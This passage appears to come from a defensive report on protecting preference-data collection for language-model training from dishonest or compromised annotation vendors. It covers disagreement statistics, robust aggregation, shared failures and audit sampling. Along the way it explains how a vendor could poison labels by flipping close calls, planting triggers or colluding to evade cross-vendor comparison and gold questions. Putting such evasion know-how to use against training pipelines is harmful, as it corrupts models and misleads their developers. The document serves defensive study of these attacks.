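Published rates fall on both sides of the 30% used so far. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the individual labels behind MultiPref, a public collection of about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures count a pair if any of its annotators disagreed, so the rate for two annotators must be lower. A rough conversion gives about 20% for MultiPref and at most 16% for HelpSteer2. Both estimates are probably too low, because Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

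In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found a much higher rate in MultiPref, where two experts labeling the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which MultiPref allowed. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the conflicts among five annotators were between one who called a tie and one who picked a side. A client that wants a usable d should therefore ask for a forced choice, or at least exclude ties when comparing vendors.

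Annotators can still disagree often when forced to choose. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators picked different winners on about 35% of the dialogue pairs that neither called a tie. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people disagreed about persuasiveness 44% of the time. At that rate, the client would need more than 200 shared items per comparison to notice a vendor reversing its choices on an entire topic. Agreement was higher in *TaP* (2025), at nearly 80% on 300 sampled pairs.

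Some of the noise comes from individuals being inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 51 of 75 cases. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that clearer guidelines and better recruitment can't bring d near zero.

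Clients also need to calculate d from raw labels rather than take it from the agreement figures published with a finished dataset, which may be calculated after filtering. While building HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured agreement on helpfulness with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after better instructions and quality control, and 0.791 after the most contested items were removed. By then, the vendor and NVIDIA had thrown out about half of all annotations, including those of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Such filtering is sensible for ordinary errors, but it would also remove disagreements caused by poisoned labels, and a dishonest vendor could use it as an excuse to delete honest labels.

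All these figures describe individual annotators, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that very few public datasets keep several labels per item. The closest thing to a two-vendor comparison is Jha's analysis of MultiPref's two workforces, ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts. Jha took the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because these were the easier pairs.

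Honest vendors with different workforces may disagree more often than honest vendors with similar ones. A two-point difference in disagreement could therefore come from a difference in workforces or from a vendor reversing 5% of its labels at random. With more shared items, the client could measure the difference more precisely but still couldn't tell which had caused it.

### Hiding among the close calls

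A dishonest vendor can cause fewer conflicts with other vendors by choosing which labels to reverse instead of reversing them at random. If honest vendors would conflict on a pair with probability dᵢ, reversing its label adds 1 − 2dᵢ to the expected number of conflicts. On a true toss-up, dᵢ is 50%, so the reversal adds nothing. A vendor can find toss-ups by having several of its own annotators label each pair honestly and noting where they split.

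Suppose that 4,000 of a vendor's 20,000 pairs are toss-ups between a longer and a shorter answer, and the vendor wants wordier chatbots. It labels the longer answer better in all 4,000. About 2,000 labels change, and the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins rises from 50% to 60%, twice the tilt in the earlier wordiness example. Its disagreement with the other vendors doesn't change at all. (Its overall preference for longer answers does change, so comparing label distributions could still expose it.)

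How much a label on a close call influences the model depends on why the call is close. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use a simplified version of DPO in which reversing a label shifts the training signal by β‖v‖, where v is the difference between the two answers' features and β is a DPO setting. The size of the shift doesn't depend on how strongly people prefer one answer. Reversing the label therefore does little when the call is close because the answers are nearly identical, but it can have a large effect when one answer is long, the other is short, and people's tastes differ.

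Many real disagreements are of the second kind. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which annotators disagreed and found that differences in length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in an answer played a part in only 14% and 24%. An attacker who wants to change a chatbot's style can therefore limit false labels to close calls with very little loss of effect. An attacker who wants the chatbot to state falsehoods will find fewer suitable pairs and will have to reverse some labels on which honest annotators agree.

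Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models trained in the usual way favored one answer about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. A vendor that slanted its labels only on the disputed pairs might therefore still give the trained model a firm preference.

In theory, the damage can be even worse. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that learns from people with different preferences. It proves that, in the worst case, one person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody else cares about. The proof uses a simplified linear model and a constructed example, so it doesn't show how likely this is in practice.

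Yang and colleagues propose a defense that doesn't require identifying the poisoned labels. The client decides how many reversed labels, K, it wants to withstand, then removes the K pairs whose reversal would shift the training signal most. This limits the effect of the remaining false labels, but it also discards honest labels on the pairs the model would have learned most from. In their experiments, the defense helped most when the attacker had concentrated on those pairs.

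### Aggregation methods built for saboteurs

With enough shared items, the client can estimate how reliable each annotator is and give more weight to the more reliable ones, instead of counting all votes equally. Several methods do this even when some annotators are trying to mislead the client.

The simplest version assumes that annotator i gives the correct label with a fixed probability pᵢ, and that honest annotators make mistakes independently. For two-way labels, define skill as sᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, so that a perfect annotator scores 1 and a coin-flipper 0. Then for any two honest annotators,

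1 − 2 × (disagreement between i and j) = sᵢ × sⱼ

In the running example, the left side is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If both annotators are equally skilled, each has s = 0.63 and p = 0.82, as before. With three honest annotators A, B and C, the client can recover each one's skill without knowing any correct answers. To get A's skill squared, the client multiplies the A–B value by the A–C value and divides by the B–C value.

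A table of such products is called a rank-one matrix. A saboteur can spoil every entry in its own row and column. To handle this, *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) uses each of an annotator's peers to make a separate estimate of that annotator's skill. The algorithm discards the F highest and F lowest estimates, where F is the number of saboteurs it allows for among any annotator's peers. It averages the rest and repeats the process until the numbers settle. A weighted vote then decides each item.

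Ma and Olshevsky added saboteurs to 17 public crowdsourcing datasets and compared their method with majority voting and a dozen others. It did best on 16 of the datasets. On five large ones, it was the only method that still worked when around half of the workers were corrupt. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker when workers share items only in sparse random patterns. It then covers a share of saboteurs that shrinks slowly as the workforce grows, and is still about 16% for ten billion workers. An earlier guarantee, from Kleindessner and Awasthi's *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018), allows almost half of workers to be saboteurs who coordinate freely, but Ma and Olshevsky point out that it requires most workers to label most items.

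*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* instead uses subspace clustering. Honest annotators' patterns of agreement with everyone else can all be built from a few common components, while a saboteur's pattern generally can't. The algorithm uses this difference to sort annotators into two groups, then classifies as honest either the larger group or the group containing an annotator the client already knows to be honest. In a simulation with 60 annotators, the version with a known honest annotator outperformed the alternatives at most proportions of saboteurs, including some above half. But when saboteurs imitated honest annotators on most items and corrupted only a few, the algorithm put everyone in one group and detected no saboteurs.

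### Why these methods weaken with a handful of vendors

The experiments used dozens or hundreds of workers, while a client might have three to five vendors. With three vendors and one possible saboteur, trimming fails because each vendor has two peers and therefore two skill estimates, and the algorithm throws out both. Ma and Olshevsky's exact condition is stricter than having an estimate left over. If every vendor shares items with every other, tolerating one dishonest vendor takes at least seven vendors. Subspace clustering needs at least five honest annotators, so it would take six vendors.

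Kleine Buening and colleagues' own remedy has a similar problem. It estimates each labeler's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. Part of its error bound grows with the number of features and shrinks only as the number of labelers rises, so the bound guarantees little with five vendors and a language model's many features.

Treating each vendor's annotators as separate workers does not get around this, even though five vendors might employ thousands of people. The dishonest vendor could invent annotators until they outnumbered all the honest ones.

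A single skill score also does little to reveal targeted attacks. A vendor that reverses 400 tea labels out of 20,000 lowers its overall accuracy from about 81.6% to 80.4%. Under the usual formula for a weighted vote, ln(p/(1 − p)), its weight falls from 1.49 to 1.41, so its votes on tea still count almost as much as before. With three to five vendors, the client would probably learn more by comparing raw conflict rates for each topic.

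*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proves that a client can tolerate even a majority of colluding saboteurs if it rates some items itself, and that the number it must rate doesn't grow with the number of workers.

### Items and answers that a vote cannot fix

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that ordinary precautions make label poisoning hard. They suggest attaching a cryptographic signature to each item and its label, so that any later change is obvious. An attacker would then have to tamper with an item before anyone labels it, or get hired as a labeler and produce enough false labels to matter without being noticed. Giving each item to several labelers makes the second attack harder.

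This argument comes from a survey, not an experiment, and Raff and colleagues had in mind an attacker who infiltrates an otherwise honest workforce. A dishonest vendor, however, controls all its labelers and can sign its own false labels. The argument is much stronger if the labelers work for separate vendors, because the attacker no longer controls every label on a shared item.

Most items aren't shared, though. If the client sends 10% of its pairs to three vendors each, every vendor labels about 24,000 pairs, 18,000 of which go to no other vendor. A vote can repair only the other 6,000. Because the client chose the shared pairs at random, a vendor's high conflict rate on them is still a warning about its whole delivery. The client can then drop that vendor's data or have another vendor relabel it.

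Written demonstrations are even harder to check this way. Two honest vendors given the same prompt will write different answers, so the client can't count disagreements or take a vote. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* makes a similar point about translations, which can differ and be equally good. The client could get labels to compare by asking a second and third vendor to rate each demonstration. Those raters might well catch bad advice about tea, but they would find nothing to object to in Draganov and colleagues' short, harmless-looking answers, which still taught other models to favor the United Kingdom.

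## Whether separate vendors fail separately

Hiring several vendors makes an honest majority likely, but only if a single cause can't compromise several of them at once.

The earlier figure of 0.12% for a dishonest majority among three vendors assumed that each had an independent 2% chance of being compromised. Now suppose that part of the 2% comes from a shared cause, such as an intruder in software that all three use. Let s be the probability of the shared cause, and c the chance that a vendor goes bad for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Then

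P(at least two of three compromised) = s + (1 − s)(3c² − 2c³)

If s is 0.5% and c is about 1.5%, each vendor's total risk is still 2%, but the probability of a bad majority rises nearly fivefold, to 0.57%.

| Probability of the shared cause | Most of three vendors compromised | Most of five vendors compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| 0.5% | 0.57% | 0.50% |
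| 1% | 1.03% | 1.00% |

Going from three vendors to five cuts the risk by a factor of 15 if they fail independently, but hardly at all if s is 0.5%, because extra vendors can't push the risk below s. (If an attack needs only one vendor, a shared cause slightly helps the client. With five vendors and s = 0.5%, the chance that at least one is compromised falls from 9.6% to 7.8%, because the compromises bunch together.)

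### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers have made the same assumption about software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of whether such programs fail independently.

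Students wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

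Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at the same individual rates.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 2,297 tests and one Irvine program failed 936. They had 325 failures in common, when by chance they should have had about two. Some parts of the problem were harder for everyone. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. About half of all the faults turned up in two or more programs.

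Knight and Leveson's programmers were students writing a short program, and nobody was trying to sabotage it, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how often vendors become dishonest together. But it does show that people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. If three honest vendors agree on a difficult medical question, they may all have made the same plausible error. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting can be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

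The assumption that failures are separate is also hard to check. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify it for systems that must almost never fail. A client similarly can't estimate a shared risk of 0.5% from experience with a handful of vendors.

### People and companies that vendors share

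Many annotators are freelancers who can work for several vendors. Nobody seems to have published how many people work for more than one of Outlier (Scale AI's platform), DataAnnotation (Surge AI's) and Mercor. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), funded by Scale AI, adjusted its estimate of about 200,000 US annotators for people who use several platforms, but doesn't give the size of the overlap. In a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers, reported in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, 55% had at least one other job, but not necessarily in annotation. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study whose participants named 20 platforms besides Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but the researchers had looked for people who used several platforms, so the study can't show how common this is.

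Clients sometimes hire vendors that recruit the same kind of freelancer. Smith (2025) reported that Meta was using contract workers from both Outlier and Alignerr, a platform run by Labelbox.

The danger comes from organized groups rather than the occasional person with two accounts. Suppose a group of colluding freelancers makes up 20% of the annotators at each of two vendors. If both vendors assign work at random, the group supplies both labels on 4% of the items sent to both vendors, and can make those labels agree. But an honest vendor would still check its annotators, so such a group is easier to stop than a dishonest vendor.

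Vendors that share a subcontractor can have many workers in common. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, GlobalLogic, whose workers rate and improve Google's AI products, employs some of them directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. A client that hired GlobalLogic and a competitor could unknowingly get part of both workforces from the same staffing firm. AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't document such a case, but a client that sees only the two main vendors' names couldn't detect one.

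Some vendors also share owners. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* uses public sources to link Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 suppliers of data work. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each, so large clients already spread their work widely. But the five companies also invest in suppliers. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and at least nine other data-work companies have received money from one or more of the five. Labelbox, one of Meta's two vendors in Smith's report, gave Meta's rival Google a board seat when Google invested in 2019.

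A minority stake doesn't let an investor rewrite labels, and nobody has accused these investors of trying. Clients have still taken seriously the risk that a vendor's investor could learn their confidential information. Google cut ties with Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's plans.

### Shared software and leaked instructions

The Mercor breach of 2026 shows how one attack can expose separate vendors. Nolan reported that a hacking group had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a tool that developers download millions of times a day. The code stole login credentials and was online for only a few hours, but Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. Any other annotation vendor that installed the tool during those hours would have faced the same risk.

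The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The stolen material may have included details of how these companies train their models. Halborn (2026) warned that knowing how OpenAI collects data could help attackers poison it. This is a prediction from a company that sells security services, but it is plausible. For example, an attacker who learned how a client selects its shared items could avoid poisoning those items.

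Some vendors also work through the same platform. Silva describes Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System, which connects directly to Appen, Clickworker and Centific's OneForma. If a client received labels from all three through a single system like this, someone who broke into that system could alter all three vendors' labels without breaking into the vendors' own computers.

Separate vendors can also fail together if they share instructions. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 Google Docs from client projects that anyone with the link could open, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google projects. Some of the files were editable, which is a worse problem than a leak. If a client kept one editable online manual for all its vendors, an intruder could add a line telling annotators to prefer answers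 that recommend a certain brand, and every honest annotator would follow it. The vendors would agree with each other as often as before, so neither a vote nor a comparison between vendors would reveal the tampering.

A client can prevent this with fairly little effort by keeping the manual read-only, storing a digital fingerprint of the approved version, and regularly checking the page that annotators actually see.

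### Annotators who ask the same language model

Vendors with different staff, owners and software may still have annotators who paste their tasks into the same chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The true number is probably higher, since researchers with more than five years' experience noticed them more often (60%). The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. (Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

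These figures are for written answers. Nobody knows whether annotators use language models as often for preference pairs, where a choice of A or B leaves no text to recognize as model-written.

Suppose that 34% of the labels at every vendor come from one model, and that the model picks the more popular answer as often as a person does. When two vendors label the same item, both labels come from the model about 12% of the time and always match, so disagreement between honest vendors falls from 30% to about 26.5%. The client might mistake this for better quality. If three vendors label each shared item, at least two of the labels come from the model on 27% of items, and its answer wins the majority vote. Any bias in the model, such as a preference for long answers, affects the labels from every vendor. An attacker who could influence the model would also affect honest vendors' labels without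 bribing or hacking any of them.

Annotators who use different models reduce this problem less than one might hope, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For one model from Google and another from the company Writer, the rate was 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so shared mistakes may persist as models improve.

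*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a legal test. On average, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

### What colluding vendors can do

Vendors may also collude. The nearest documented case comes from market research. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, senior leaders at the survey company Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating data. They recruited people known as "ants", who posed as genuine respondents for a small fee. Daily Research News Online reports that, according to the indictment, the operation moved to a new company, Slice, in 2018. Op4G was based in New Hampshire and Slice in Illinois, but one of the conspirators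 had moved from Op4G to Slice.

The conspirators told each other and the ants how to avoid detection, including how to answer screening questions, how long to stay on each survey, and how to hide their locations. The two companies billed clients more than $10 million for tainted work, and in later years false data brought in about 90% of their revenue. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) describes a psychologist who had first worked with Op4G more than a decade earlier and learned of the fraud from a press release in April 2025.

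The conspirators wanted money and weren't trying to make anyone's model misbehave. But a client that hired Op4G and Slice to check each other would have believed it had two independent vendors when it really had one.

Colluding annotation vendors could compare their work queues to find the items a client has sent to more than one of them. Suppose a client sends each shared item to all three of its vendors, A, B and C, and that B and C collude. Any item in both their queues must be shared, so they can label every shared item honestly and poison the rest, and the client won't detect the poison by comparing labels. Sending each shared item to only two vendors hides the overlap better, though it gives up the majority vote that three labels allow. B and C can then find the items they share with each other, but not the ones either shares with A, which make up half of each vendor's shared items.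 Poisoning items outside the known ones therefore still risks detection.

Colluders can also use the vote against honest vendors. Suppose the client in the running example sends each of 10,000 items to three of its five vendors, chosen at random, and B and C both receive 3,000 of those items. If B and C agree on a reversed label for each of the 3,000 and label all their other shared items honestly, they win all 3,000 votes, and only the honest third vendor can be outvoted. Each honest vendor is then the odd one out on about 24% of its shared items, up from 15%, while B and C are the odd ones out on only 7.5%. A client that ranked its vendors by this measure would trust B and C most.

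Checking how often each pair of vendors agrees reveals more. B and C never disagree on the 3,000 items they share, whereas two honest vendors would disagree on about 900. To hide this, B and C would have to disagree with each other on purpose, and whenever they did, the honest vendor would decide the vote. Unusually high agreement is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove collusion, since two vendors whose annotators use the same chatbot would also agree more often.

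The client can also make collusion harder by requiring B to deliver its labels before C receives any of the shared items. C can still copy B's false labels, but B has to choose which items to mislabel without knowing which ones C will get. This slows the project down, and it doesn't help if most of the vendors are colluding. In that case the client needs its own labels.

### What a client can check

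Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways duplicate parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance. A client can do something similar by listing the owners, subcontractors, platforms and staff that each pair of vendors has in common.

Contracts can require vendors to disclose their subcontractors, owners and main software. The client can check owners against company registers, at least in countries that have good ones, but it mostly has to take a vendor's word about who does the work. Even an honest vendor may not know who does the work if its subcontractors hire their own subcontractors. Software lists are more useful after an attack than before it. With them, a client couldn't have predicted the LiteLLM attack but could have identified within minutes which vendors to suspend.

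A client can check whether the same people work for two vendors without learning their names. Each vendor could convert its annotators' identity numbers into scrambled codes using the same secret key, and the client could look for matches. However, AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar platforms, so one person could appear as several by buying accounts under different names. A dishonest vendor could also make up the codes, so the check works only on vendors that are honest but careless.

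For written work, the client can search for near-duplicate text across vendors. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 of the 44 researchers who had noticed language-model answers said that high similarity between workers' answers was one of the signs. A match might mean a shared annotator, a shared chatbot or a copied file, and the client would have to find out which. A vendor can also hide copying by having a language model rewrite each copy, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from ones written with a model's help. Monitoring annotators' screens doesn't solve this problem. Outsource Accelerator describes time-tracking software that is supposed to stop Mercor's contractors from using AI for their work, but a dishonest vendor could falsify the records from such software.

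The client can also make shared items harder to match by changing them slightly for each vendor. It can easily swap the order of the two answers, and it can rephrase the prompt to defeat a search for identical text. Vendors could still use a language model to look for items with the same meaning. Rewriting the answers as well would hide the match better, but the two vendors would then be judging different texts, and some of their disagreement would come from the client's edits.

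## Secret audit samples labeled by the client

Comparing vendors with each other works only if enough of them are honest, and it can't reveal a mistake they all share. To avoid both problems, the client can have its own trusted staff label a small audit sample and check how often the vendor's labels match theirs. The vendor doesn't know which items are in the sample.

### Planted items and draws after delivery

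The client can choose the audit sample before or after the vendor does the work. If it chooses before, it labels some items and hides them in the vendor's queue. Crowdsourcing researchers call these planted items gold or golden questions. If it chooses after, it waits for the complete delivery, then labels a random sample of it.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both designs. That is reasonable if annotators are only careless, but a dishonest vendor will look for the planted items, label them honestly and poison the rest.

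Planted items are often easy to find because clients reuse them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers can flag gold questions when the same small pool is used repeatedly. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, shows that a group of colluding workers can exploit the pool's limited size. Crowd workers have to organize themselves to do this, but a vendor already sees every annotator's queue and can search for items that appear more than once or that appeared in an earlier order.

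A vendor may be able to guess which items are planted even if the client uses each one only once. Clients tend to plant items with clear answers, because an item is of little use as a check if honest people disagree about it. A vendor could use a publicly available reward model to find the most one-sided pairs in its queue, label all of those honestly, and reverse labels only among the close calls. An attacker would want to hide reversed labels among close calls anyway, as the section on shared items explained.

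If the client draws the audit sample after delivery, the vendor can't look for the audited items beforehand because nobody has chosen them yet. This holds only if the delivery is final, so the client should record a digital fingerprint of the file when it arrives and refuse corrections until the audit is over. The client should also draw the items with random numbers that the vendor can't predict. Its staff should label each item without seeing the vendor's label, since people who see an answer first tend to go along with it.

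With planted items, the client can still catch a careless vendor in the first week of a three-month project, and can reuse the items across several vendors without labeling them again. If the client uses both designs and a vendor does much better on planted items than on equally clear items drawn after delivery, the vendor has probably learned to recognize the planted ones.

### Keeping the audit labels secret

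The client should give the audit labels only to a few people who don't manage the vendors or write their feedback. It shouldn't keep the labels in the same shared folders as the vendors' instructions. Scale AI, for example, left some such instructions open to anyone with a link. If the client hires contractors for the audit, it should make sure they don't work for any of the vendors.

The client can still reveal which items it audited by asking for rework. Suppose a vendor has poisoned 1,000 of its 20,000 items, and the client audits 300 and recognizes all 15 poisoned ones. If the client sends those 15 back, the vendor will fix them and 985 poisoned items will remain. If the client had planted those 15, the vendor also learns which items to label honestly next time. The client would do better to reject the whole delivery or have another vendor relabel it.

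Scores leak information more slowly. If the client reuses its planted items and tells the vendor the score each time, the vendor can change its labels on one group of items, see whether the score moves, and gradually locate the planted items. Drawing a new sample after each delivery avoids this problem, because knowing which items the client checked last time doesn't help the vendor predict the next sample. If the client explained each disagreement in detail, the vendor would still learn which false labels the client is likely to accept as differences of opinion.

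### Drawing a poisoned item and recognizing it

Suppose that a vendor has poisoned a share p of its items. One random draw misses the poison with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

P(at least one poisoned item in the sample) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the client needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p. That comes to 59 items if the vendor has poisoned 5% of its delivery, 299 if it has poisoned 1%, and 2,995 if it has poisoned 0.1%. (The formula treats the delivery as very large. If exactly 20 of 20,000 items are poisoned, about 2,780 draws are enough.)

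These sample sizes are enough only if the client can recognize a poisoned item. The client would often recognize a poisoned demonstration. If a vendor had slipped praise for Starbucks into 5% of its answers, someone reading 59 of them would probably notice. But a reversed preference label looks just like an honest difference of opinion.

Suppose that the client's careful labels conflict with an honest vendor's on 20% of pairs, or about 12 in a sample of 59. The disagreement formula for shared items gives a rate of 23%, or between 13 and 14 conflicts, for a vendor that reverses 5% of its labels at random. The client's sample from that vendor very likely includes a poisoned item, but the client can't tell which of the conflicts it is, or whether there is one at all.

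To notice the rise itself, the client needs

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the honest disagreement rate and p₁ is the rate under attack. As before, the constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real attack. For 20% and 23%, n is about 1,100.

| Share of labels reversed | Items needed to draw one (95% chance) | Items needed to notice the rise in disagreement |
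|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 50 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 299 | 27,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.8 million |

The sample sizes in the first column grow in proportion to 1/p and those in the second in proportion to 1/p², so the gap widens as the attack gets smaller. At 1%, the client would have to audit more items than the vendor delivered.

Even 1,100 is optimistic, because it is the number needed when the client already knows that the honest rate is 20%. If the client has to estimate that rate by auditing vendors it believes are honest, it needs about 2,300 items on each side of the comparison. If the client knows the honest rate but it is 30%, it needs about 3,300. The client can lower the rate by having several of its own people label each pair and vote, but that multiplies the work.

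### Sampling by topic and by risk

A random sample contains very few examples of any rare subject. Suppose that 40 of a vendor's 20,000 pairs are about drug doses, and the vendor reverses all 40. A random audit of 500 pairs would include one of them on average, and more than a third of such audits would include none.

The client can instead sort the delivery by subject and draw a fixed number of pairs from each subject it worries about. If an honest vendor conflicts with the client on 20% of pairs, one that has reversed every label in a subject will conflict on 80% of the pairs in that subject. Four pairs are therefore enough to test a single suspected subject. Three or more conflicts would occur 2.7% of the time with an honest vendor and 82% of the time with the attacker.

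A client with 50 subjects to watch could draw ten pairs from each, 500 in all, and investigate any subject with at least seven conflicts. The chance of a false alarm anywhere would be about 4%, and the chance of catching a completely reversed subject would be 88%. (To estimate the vendor's overall disagreement rate from such a sample, the client has to weight each subject by its true share of the delivery.)

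The client might also sample by risk, drawing more heavily from pairs where the vendor's label contradicts a reward model trained on other vendors' data, or from prompts that touch on weapons or medicine. A vendor that learned the rule could confine its dishonest labels to other pairs, so the client should keep part of the audit random.

None of this helps much against a trigger the client hasn't thought of. If a vendor reverses all 100 labels on pairs containing some trigger word, a random audit of 1,100 pairs would include only five or six of them. Those would add about three conflicts to the 220 expected from an honest vendor, and chance alone typically moves that total by about 13. If the client knew the word, it could detect the reversal by auditing four pairs that contain it.

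The client could search the audited pairs for words that appear mostly in conflicts. But if 5,000 words each appeared in five audited pairs, an honest vendor would probably have one or two words that were in conflict all five times by chance, while the real trigger would be in conflict all five times only about a third of the time. Testing suspicious words on fresh pairs is worthwhile, but the trigger may also be a phrase, a writing style or a combination of features that no word list contains. Auditing labels also cannot detect poisoned data in which every label is right.

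### Tests built for careless annotators

The most detailed research on audits of preference labels is about people who don't try hard enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator labels a share η of items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. An expert then checks a random sample. The two agree on an item with probability

P(agreement with the expert) = (1 + cη) / 2

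where c measures how clear-cut the items are and how far careful annotators share the expert's views. If a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 80% of the time, c is 0.6. If the annotator then starts guessing on a tenth of the items, agreement falls to 77%.

That has the same effect as reversing 5% of labels at random, because half of the coin flips give the label the annotator would have chosen anyway. The client therefore can't tell from an overall agreement rate whether a vendor is slightly lazy or is sabotaging 5% of its labels. The client might reasonably attribute the 77% to laziness and ask for more care.

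Liu, Wang and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to any test, however clever. The chance of passing a bad annotator plus the chance of failing a good one is at least

½ × e^(−nD)

where n is the number of audited items and D measures how different the two annotators' labels look on each item. D is small when most pairs are close calls. In the running example, an honest annotator picks the more popular answer 82% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items does so about 76% of the time. D is then about 0.013, so no test can bring the two error chances below a combined 10% with fewer than 126 items.

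On three of the four preference datasets in the paper, this best case required between 100 and 500 audited items per annotator. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider such audits impractical. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week and experts have to recheck several hundred, the company might as well hire the experts to do the labeling, and it would then need a way to check them. This objection is weaker when the client audits a whole vendor, since one sample of 1,100 items is only 5.5% of a 20,000-item delivery.

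#### Golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues, an overlapping team, modeled how to reward careful work by paying an annotator a bonus for doing well enough on n golden questions. Adding questions makes the bonus decision more reliable, but only slowly, because an annotator who wants the bonus for as little work as possible responds to a more precise test by aiming closer to the pass mark, where luck still matters. The variance of the decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 questions to 400 reduces it by a factor of about 2.3. It would shrink much faster if the annotator's effort were fixed.

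A dishonest vendor has the same reason to aim for the pass mark. If the client announced it would reject any vendor with more than 25% disagreement, and honest vendors had 20%, an attacker could reverse about 8% of its labels before its expected rate reached the limit. The client should therefore keep the limit secret. The bonus is a much weaker defense against sabotage, since an attacker may value a planted backdoor far more than the bonus.

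The model also suggests that a good golden question should have a nearly certain answer and look like all the other questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues select such questions by choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

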